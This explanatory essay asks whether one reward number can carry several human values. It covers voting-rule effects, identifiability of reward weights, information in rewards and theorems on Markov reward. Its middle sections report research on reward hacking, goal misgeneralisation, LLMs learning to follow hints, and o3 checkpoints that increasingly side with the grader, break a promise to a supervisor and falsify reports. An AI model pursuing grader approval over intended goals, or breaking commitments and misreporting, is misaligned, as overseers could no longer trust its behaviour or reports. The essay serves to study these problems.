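The blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons on average. The schedule wins 70%, because it gets 40% against the blunt reply and 100% against the vague one. The vague reply wins 20%. If we set the schedule's reward at 0, the blunt reply gets −0.31 and the vague one −1.55. Training on these rewards would favour launch schedules, although most raters prefer the blunt reply to either alternative.

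The rewards must rank the replies in the same order as their average win rates. At the best fit, each reply's predicted win rates have the same sum as its actual win rates. For the blunt reply, 42 + 78 equals 60 + 60. A reply with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its total, and therefore its average win rate, must also be higher.

Without the vague reply, the blunt one would have beaten the schedule three votes to two and received the higher reward. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that preference learning inherits known weaknesses of the Borda count. The Borda count can pass over an option that a majority prefers to every other, and adding near-copies of an option can change the result. They also describe training losses that approximate other voting rules, so developers who choose a loss are in effect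 choosing a voting rule. The Borda result isn't obviously wrong here, since no rater ranked the schedule last and two ranked the blunt reply last.

The count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information matters a lot to a minority. Say 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it and 20% each gain 10. The average effect is −0.8 + 2.0 = +1.2, but responses that include the information lose 80% of their comparisons with responses that omit it, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

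If the minority gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be right. The choices would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices could get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average benefit. However, the fitted order does match the order of average benefit if hidden differences act like the same kind of random noise on every option.

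Hidden context can also be the value that a rater was asked to judge. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves.

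They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, and estimated how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. This was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the combined set. Much of what determined the scores in the combined set was therefore missing from the text, as one would expect if the model isn't told which value each rater was judging.

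### Should each person have their own reward?

Pooling may do little harm if the aim is only to rank whole models. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators judged the same items. They disagreed substantially about individual items but produced identical rankings of the models. These disagreements do matter for a chatbot, though, because it has to answer individual questions.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should learn each person's preferences separately. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled reward favours directness for everyone. The mismatch grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60/40 on three unrelated matters of style, only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea contends that adapting the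 model to each user could serve people with minority preferences better without making anyone else worse off.

One objection is that common standards make AI systems accountable. An auditor can test one model's behaviour, but it's much harder to check a model that behaves differently for millions of users. Gârbacea replies that developers could let tone, length and technical detail vary while keeping accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

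Fitting a separate reward to each person's preferences seems reasonable for style, but it is less helpful when values conflict. The owner of a business plan that will lose money may want encouragement. How prominently a reply should mention the loss is partly a matter of tone and partly one of honesty, so someone still has to decide how much the owner's preferences should control it. A personal reward could stop one rater's preferences from cancelling another's, but it would still be one number, so replies with different mixes of honesty and kindness could still get the same score.

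## Can a learner work out the separate values from many single numbers?

The biggest flaw in the comparison with the eye is that the learner receives each reward together with the full text of the output that earned it, whereas a rod's response comes with no record of the light that caused it.

The text matters because it sets the direction of the update, which is the gradient of the output's log-probability and differs between outputs. The advantage only scales or reverses that direction.

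The earlier example hid this by giving each reply to the business owner its own parameter. Suppose instead that the policy has just two parameters, which it uses for every prompt. One makes blunt replies more likely, and the other makes detailed replies more likely. A reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of the parameters for the features it has. For a policy like this, the gradient is

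$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \phi(y) - \bar\phi(x).$$

Here φ(y) lists the reply's features, and φ̄(x) is their average over the policy's possible replies to the prompt. The blunt reply has the features (1, 0), the launch schedule (0, 1) and the vague reply (0, 0). If each has probability 1/3, the average is (1/3, 1/3), and the gradient is (2/3, −1/3) for the blunt reply and (−1/3, 2/3) for the launch schedule.

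The blunt reply and the launch schedule both had an advantage of +2. With a step size of 0.5, an update on the blunt reply alone raises the bluntness parameter by 0.67 and lowers the detail parameter by 0.33. If another user then asks for comments on an essay, and the policy can write either a blunt reply or a detailed one, the chance of the blunt reply is 73%, up from 50% before the update. An update on the launch schedule instead would have lowered it to 27%. Equal rewards can therefore have opposite effects on a prompt that wasn't used in training.

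### Working out the weights

Suppose a grader computes every reward as

$$r = 2h + f,$$

where h is how helpful an output is and f is how flattering it is, and the learner doesn't know the weights. A reward of 2 is ambiguous on its own, since it could come from h = 1 and f = 0 or from h = 0 and f = 2. But if the learner can recognise helpfulness and flattery in its own outputs, two rewards are enough. A purely helpful output (h = 1, f = 0) earns 2, and a purely flattering one (h = 0, f = 1) earns 1, which reveals both weights.

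Mixed outputs work too. If an output with h = 3 and f = 1 earns 7, and one with h = 1 and f = 3 earns 5, then

$$3w_h + w_f = 7, \qquad w_h + 3w_f = 5,$$

and the only solution is again 2 and 1. With k features, k outputs are enough, as long as no output's list of features is a weighted sum of the others'. If the rewards are noisy, the learner needs more outputs so that the errors average out.

The learner's equations are similar to the pair for the two-pigment eye, but the eye has fixed sensitivities and has to infer the light, whereas the learner has the output and has to infer the weights. Vision scientists are in the learner's position when they measure a receptor. Using only one kind of turtle cone, Baylor and Hodgkin could work out how much less sensitive it was at 644 nanometres than at 539, because they knew which lights they had used.

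The learner therefore recovers the weight on each feature, but it can't recover the value profile of an output it hasn't seen. Given only that a hidden reply to the business owner scored 10, even a learner that knew the weights perfectly couldn't tell whether it was the blunt reply or the launch schedule. The aliasing remains, but a learner that already has the reply rarely needs to undo it.

Ordinary training makes features more common if they tend to accompany higher rewards, which over many updates has a similar effect to solving these equations explicitly. The network must also be able to detect the features. Bluntness is visible in the wording of a reply, but honesty may not be. Whether "this plan will make money" is false depends on the plan and the market, so the text is a less complete record of an output's values than a spectrum is of a light.

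### When two features always appear together

Suppose every output in training is as flattering as it is helpful, so that h and f are always equal. The reward is then 3h. Weights of 2 and 1 fit every observation, but so does any other pair that sums to 3, such as 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. More outputs of the same kind would fit all these pairs equally well.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine it. Here the sum of the weights is identifiable, but neither weight is. This matters when the learner produces a new kind of output. For an output that is helpful but not flattering (h = 1, f = 0), the three pairs of weights predict rewards of 2, 3 and 0, so the actual reward for one such output would show which pair is correct.

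Features that usually but not always appear together cause a milder problem. In a standard regression with two features, a correlation of 0.9 between them means the learner needs about 5 times as much data to estimate each weight as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99, it needs about 50 times as much.

GRPO also discards some information, because it compares replies to the same prompt. If all the replies in a group are equally honest, honesty adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the average removes it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the overall scale, so rewards of 2h + f and 20h + 10f lead to the same updates. The learner can therefore work out at most the ratio of the weights.

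Inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour is even harder. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does.

In a well-known example from CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of to collect the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, along with a medical system that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Researchers call failures like the one in CoinRun goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but it had no training levels in which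 going right and reaching the coin were different things.

Some variation across episodes may be enough for a learner to separate the values, although it can still learn the wrong goal first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in a third phase.

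### A shortcut in a language model

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) created the same kind of confusion in a small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models at each level on 1,600 questions, with eight responses per question.

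They then tested the models on 512 questions, asking each one twice with different wrong hints to see whether the answer followed the hint. When training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect. When they had been right half the time, one of the three models followed almost every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. Models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the test questions right.

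The example question in the paper has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Above that level, following the hint and answering correctly are correlated, but not perfectly. When the hint was right 50% of the time, about 800 of the 1,600 training questions had a wrong hint, and on those the learner could earn a reward only by doing the arithmetic.

Some models may still have failed to learn the difference because a policy generates its own training data. Once a model follows every hint, all eight of its responses to a question give the same answer, so they all get the same reward whether the hint is right or wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A policy learns only from differences among the outputs it happens to produce, so it can't choose which cases to look at as a person doing a regression can.

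To track such changes, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that belongs to the output itself, it is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, T is its average over the policy's outputs, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are flattering, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering output by 1.2 and of every other output by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of flattering outputs rises from 50% to 60%. The equation applies whether or not the reward had anything to do with flattery.

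Soubki and colleagues also simulated a case in which a hidden quality determined the reward and a separate trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They call this hitchhiking. In the hint experiment, their estimates from the equation came within 0.016 of the measured change. This supports their measurements, but the equation only accounts for changes between two points in training and, as they acknowledge, can't forecast how a run will turn out.

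### How much information is in a reward?

Perhaps one number per output simply contains too little information to teach a model several values. The AI company behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes a related argument about how much a model can learn from rewards. When a model learns to reproduce a text, every token provides some information, so the total grows with the length of the text. In policy-gradient training, the advantage drives the learning, and it provides a roughly constant number of bits per episode, however long the output is. (An episode is one attempt at a task, and a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

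In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Even its smallest version had about 3 million parameters here, nearly ten times the number of bits, and it performed as well as training the whole model.

One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail reward can provide on average. If p is the chance of success, the average is

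$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A reward with two possible values provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information when both values are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.1, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 0.01. A reward with 11 possible values could provide up to about 3.5 bits.

*sft v rl* (2025) collects some posts by other researchers who objected to the argument. Rishabh Agarwal pointed out that a reward for a one-in-a-million success should change the model more than a reward for a one-in-ten success. The first provides about 20 bits and the second about 3.3. But one-in-a-million successes provide only about 0.00002 bits per attempt on average, so Agarwal's point is compatible with the limit on the average. Susan Zhang objected that the limit comes from giving one pass-or-fail reward for the whole output. If training scores intermediate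 steps or individual tokens, the information can grow with length again.

Another objection is that the number of bits matters less than what they are about. Most of the information in a text concerns which word comes next, and much of it is irrelevant to whether an answer succeeds. A reward contains far less information, but all of it concerns success as the grader measures it. If the model already has the necessary abilities from training on text, the reward only has to make the model more likely to use them, which may take very few bits, while learning a language from scratch would take far more.

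Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an update could be. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to solve school maths problems but let only 13 numbers change, which take up 26 bytes. Starting from 76%, reinforcement learning brought its accuracy to 91%, while training on worked solutions brought it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the results were 95% and 84%. (A separate table in the paper gives the untrained model 88% on the same problems, so the size of the gain depends on how one measures the starting point.)

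Morris and colleagues agree that rewards carry few bits, but they argue that rewards separate what matters from what doesn't. Features that matter are correlated with the reward and others are not, so over many fresh samples the effects of the features that matter build up and the effects of the others cancel out. This explains how a policy can learn about particular features from single numbers. But hints that are often right are also correlated with the reward, and so is flattery if the grader's favourite answers happen to be flattering, so resampling builds up their effects too.

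A shortage of bits therefore doesn't seem to cause the confusion. Each model in the hint experiment received 12,800 pass-or-fail rewards, and choosing between arithmetic and hint-following takes about one bit. The models that learned the wrong strategy needed rewards that favoured one strategy over the other, but they stopped producing the responses that could have earned them.

### Was the output good, or did it please the grader?

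The feature "the grader liked it" always equals the reward, however much the outputs vary. In the regression, a weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on all others therefore fits any possible training data perfectly, so a reward can't show whether an output was good or merely pleased the grader.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use "reward-seeking" to mean how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, or earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A boat in a racing game that circles for points is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the designers wanted.

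A model seeking reward and a model trying to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different authorities preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the researchers could attribute the difference between them to what each had learned about the grader.

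The documents had to include both sets of preferences because, in earlier tests that described only one authority, the models often inferred that other authorities must want the same thing. That made it impossible to tell whom the models were trying to please. The design resembles silent substitution in vision research, except that the two signals move in opposite directions instead of one staying constant.

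The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader slightly.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two. The model's choices between authorities other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

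Another experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either figure. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

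Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to side with the grader. For one choice of coding style, this tendency shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to reward-hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The effect may not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The o3 results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

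Varied training may be part of the explanation. Running to the right helps in one game and writing extra tests helps in some coding tasks, but working out what the grader rewards and doing it helps in every task. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets about 1% of the reinforcement that a general strategy can get.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Arguments of this kind have mostly been qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers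 test these arguments.

This makes the usual remedy for confounded features, varying the training levels or tasks, less attractive. Moving the coin around would teach the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin, because running right would no longer reliably earn reward. But pleasing the grader would earn reward on any new level or task, and if the toy model is right, adding more of them makes that strategy more likely. Developers could still improve the grader so that pleasing it requires better outputs. This would change a reward-seeker's behavior, but developers still could not infer its motive from the rewards.

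### Reward as evidence

A learner might avoid some of these problems if it treated rewards as evidence about what is good. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that natural minds do this. In reinforcement learning, reward normally both drives learning and is what the agent ultimately pursues. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, simple innate signals from things like food and injury drive learning. If these signals were also the ultimate goal, science and love would matter only as ways to produce them, and the best possible life would be to press a button that produced them directly.

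De Font-Reaulx treats a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and pursue, much as the brain uses signals from the retina to update its estimate of how far away an object is. That estimate is about the object's distance, not the signals. Someone who knows that a reward was artificially produced can discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

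A learner can treat each reward as evidence about what is valuable and update its probabilities in the ordinary way. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that value lies in helpfulness or in flattery, and an output that is helpful but not flattering gets a high reward. If that reward was 80% likely under the helpfulness hypothesis and 30% likely under the flattery hypothesis, the probability of the helpfulness hypothesis rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the output had been both helpful and flattering, and a high reward was 80% likely under either hypothesis, the probability would have stayed at 50%. So a learner that treats rewards as evidence still needs outputs that separate the features.

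De Font-Reaulx also says that this kind of learning succeeds only if the learner has a correct model of how signals relate to value and the signals are not systematically misleading. If value lies in healthy eating but the signals track sugar, the learner's estimates will not settle on the true values, however many meals it tries. A grader that consistently prefers flattering answers would mislead a learner in the same way.

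Other information can correct the estimate. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less, without eating it. A policy that learned about its outputs only through one grader's rewards would have no such information to check those rewards against. A language model does have some, because before reinforcement learning begins it has learned from a great deal of text about what people value and how graders make mistakes. The late o3 checkpoints evidently had such information too, since the documents described what OpenAI's leadership wanted. The checkpoints often used it to tell the leadership apart from the grader, and then sided with the grader.

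## Is one number enough if all that matters is which option to choose?

Someone choosing between two replies needs to know which is better, but not necessarily why. Aliasing therefore harms the choice only when two options get the same number although one is better. If the judge who gave 10 to both the blunt reply and the launch schedule really considers them equally good, a policy loses nothing by treating them alike. Similarly, an animal that only had to swim towards the brightest water could manage with one photopigment.

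### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward, a single number received over time (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). He apparently meant this strictly. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that, after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

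In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, memory and language, can all arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Their proposal could be true even if some goals didn't fit into one number. But they also write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods designed for several objectives as solving special cases that a general solution would also cover.

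Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They point out that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so the scalar problem is the special case, and methods that handle lists also handle it. Both arguments leave open whether every goal fits into one number. Longer lists express something new only if some goals don't, and scalar methods would then miss those goals.

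### Three replies and a coin toss

Vamplew and colleagues' main mathematical objection concerns weighted sums. Suppose a policy can write three replies, scored for honesty and helpfulness. The first is honest but useless and scores (1, 0), the second is useful but dishonest and scores (0, 1), and the third scores (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one value without being worse on another. Switching from the third reply to the first, for example, gains honesty but loses helpfulness.

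If honesty has a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the replies score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third reply never wins. On a graph, it lies just below the straight line between the other two. If it were at (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line and win under equal weights.

A person who cares about balance might still prefer the third reply. If each reply is rated by the lower of its two scores, the ratings are 0, 0 and 0.45, so the third wins. Each rating is also a single number, so the objection counts against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general.

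Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that other rules are possible but describe their drawbacks. If an agent is scored on honesty and helpfulness over many steps, nobody can calculate the lower of the two totals until the end, so the agent gets no reward before then and learns slowly. Its best next step may also depend on both totals so far, so it needs a record of them. These drawbacks are smaller for language models, because their training often gives one reward per finished reply anyway, and the text so far already contains the record.

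A policy that chooses at random causes a deeper problem. Suppose it writes the first reply half the time and the second reply otherwise. Its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beat the third reply's (0.45, 0.45) on both values. How it compares with a policy that always writes the third reply depends on whether we take the lower of the two scores before or after averaging.

| | Always first | Always second | Always third | Coin toss between first and second |
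|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower score of each reply, then average | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average each value, then take the lower average | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Vamplew and colleagues call the first quantity the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. An agent whose rewards arrive already combined into single numbers can only maximise the expected scalarised return. If the two replies earn rewards of r₁ and r₂, the coin toss earns (r₁ + r₂)/2 on average, which can't be higher than both r₁ and r₂. So no reward for individual replies can make the coin toss better than both always writing the first reply and always writing the second.

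For honesty and helpfulness, it usually makes sense to judge each reply separately. A user who gets a dishonest answer isn't compensated by another user's honest but useless one, so the lower-score rule works and one number is enough. But suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot to name a local plumber, and two plumbers are equally good. Sending half the customers to each is fairer than sending everyone to the same one. Each reply names only one plumber, so a reward that depends on one reply at a time can't favour the even split.

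### What preferences have to be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history happens. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of rational choice under uncertainty in the 1940s:

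- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed, but having no view about how they compare is not.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if the alternative prize is the same in both gambles.
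- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

These conditions make it possible to assign each option a number. Suppose an apple gets 1, chocolate gets 0, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. The banana then gets 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if options can be numbered so that the better gamble always has the higher probability-weighted average. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

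The preference for sharing customers between two plumbers violates independence. If naming either plumber is equally good, independence implies that swapping one for the other inside a gamble makes no difference, so tossing a coin between them is no better than always naming the same one.

Bowling and colleagues find the same conflict in goals that maximise one quantity while keeping another at or above a limit. Suppose developers want the highest average helpfulness, provided that average safety is at least 0. Policy A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Policy B scores 6 for helpfulness but −1 for safety, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose each policy is used half the time, and policy C, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, is used the other half. A with C averages 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while B with C averages 3 and 0. Both mixtures meet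 the limit, so the one with B is better.

This goal also violates continuity. Policy D, with 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, ranks between A and B. Any mixture of A and B that includes even a little of B has an average safety below 0, so it is worse than D, and there is no break-even point.

A common workaround is to add safety to the reward with a suitable weight. With a weight of 3, policy A scores 2, B scores 6 − 3 = 3 and C scores 0 + 3 = 3. The best policy under the original goal is to use B and C half the time each. The weighted reward correctly scores A lowest, but it gives the unsafe policy of always using B the same score as this mixture. With a slightly lower weight, always using B would score highest, and with a slightly higher one, always using C would.

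In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that animals often have goals of this form, such as gathering food while keeping danger within a survivable limit. They concede that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number. In their view the difficulty comes from the limits, but it arises only if the limit applies to an average. If the rule is instead that no single reply may be unsafe, the reward can give every unsafe reply a very low score.

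One number is not enough, even for choosing between options, if safety must have absolute priority over everything else. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. No finite penalty has this effect. If the penalty for disaster is 1,000,000 points, an agent will accept a one-in-ten-million chance of it to gain 1 point, because the risk lowers its average score by only 0.1 points. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that preferences which satisfy the other three conditions but not continuity can still be represented by a list of numbers compared in order. In the setting Shakerinava and colleagues study, two numbers are enough, and the second matters only if the first is tied.

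Under such strict priority, the second number would hardly ever matter, because almost any two real actions differ slightly in how likely they are to cause a disaster. A chatbot following this rule would choose a useless reply over an excellent one to avoid an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster. Most people who say that safety comes first probably mean that it should have a very large weight, and one number can represent that.

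Independence is more contested. Economists long doubted it, and experiments have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave is separate from which goals they can state. This answer works for someone who breaks the conditions by mistake, but not for someone who has thought about the plumbers and still wants to share out the customers.

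### Rewards that add up over time

The four conditions give a number to a whole history, such as a finished reply or a complete game. Reinforcement learning often assigns rewards step by step and adds them up. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current situation and action, and not on how the agent got there. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of the numbers above, it is

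$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

Here A and B are two possible futures, t is a step that comes before them, and u is the number for a history. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to both futures may shrink the difference between them, but it must never reverse it, and the amount of shrinkage can depend only on that step. The value of a history then breaks up into a reward for the first step plus a discounted value for the rest:

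$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For example, suppose two futures are worth 10 and 6. If both follow a first step with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.9, the full histories are worth 10 and 6.4, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 3.6. Under this interpretation of a goal, a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible observations and actions, and that policies are compared by the histories they eventually produce.

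Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction but must always keep to the same one. Similarly, suppose a writer may use either British or American spelling in a two-paragraph text, but must be consistent. British spelling earns a reward of *a* in the first paragraph and *c* in the second, while American spelling earns *b* in the first and *d* in the second.

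| First paragraph | Second paragraph | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| British | British | a + c |
| American | American | b + d |
| British | American | a + d |
| American | British | b + c |

The totals for the two consistent texts add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two inconsistent ones. So the consistent texts can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones, whatever the four rewards are. The task also violates the fifth condition, because changing the spelling in the first paragraph reverses which second paragraph is better.

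A task can be specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent might take. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these, some tasks have no suitable reward. Their proofs assume a finite environment, a fixed discount factor, and rewards and policies without randomness. They also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, and tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

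However, the spelling problem comes from a lack of memory. If the reward for the second paragraph can depend on the spelling in the first, a single number is enough, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The memory limit doesn't apply to a reward model that scores a finished reply, because its input is the whole text. It also doesn't apply directly to Silver and colleagues, whose definition of an environment allows a reward to depend on everything that has happened so far.

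### Several objectives and one Markov reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a task with several Markov rewards reduces to a task with one only if its goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the original rewards. Goals such as maximising the lowest total, reaching as many targets as possible, or giving one reward strict priority cannot be reduced this way, except in trivial cases. For instance, if honesty always had the lowest total, maximising the lowest total would mean maximising honesty.

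Skalse and Abate's result doesn't contradict the success of the lower-score rule with the three replies, because they define their goals on each policy's average totals. Their version of the rule would favour the coin toss. They also keep the situations, actions and discount factor the same, so the new reward can't depend on a longer memory or a different description of the task.

Skalse and Abate's theorem requires the single reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to put the best one first. It is easy to make one chosen policy the best, at least if it always does the same thing in the same situation, by giving 1 for every action it would take and 0 for every other action. But a developer who could write this reward would already know how the agent should behave. Skalse and Abate argue that the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the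 best one.

Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. If the points come all at once, using their square root as the reward represents this preference: √5 is about 2.24, while half of √11 is about 1.66. If the points accumulate over many steps, no Markov reward can generally add up to the square root of the total. They prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence the same way, their totals can differ only by a shift and a change of scale. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always the case in practice.

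They mention an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each situation. A language model's output has this shape, because the only way to reach an unfinished text is to add its words in order. A developer can therefore give a finished text any score, including one that penalises risk. In this case, Silver and colleagues are right that one number can represent an attitude to risk, though they would be wrong about Markov rewards in general.

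Using several rewards helps with tasks like consistent spelling. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum for each reward and accepts only policies that reach all of them. For the two paragraphs, the first reward could be +1 for American spelling in the first paragraph and −1 for American spelling in the second, and the second reward could be the reverse. Both consistent texts then get 0 on both rewards, while each inconsistent text gets −1 on one of them. Requiring at least 0 on both rewards therefore accepts the consistent texts and rejects the inconsistent ones, without any memory of the first paragraph.

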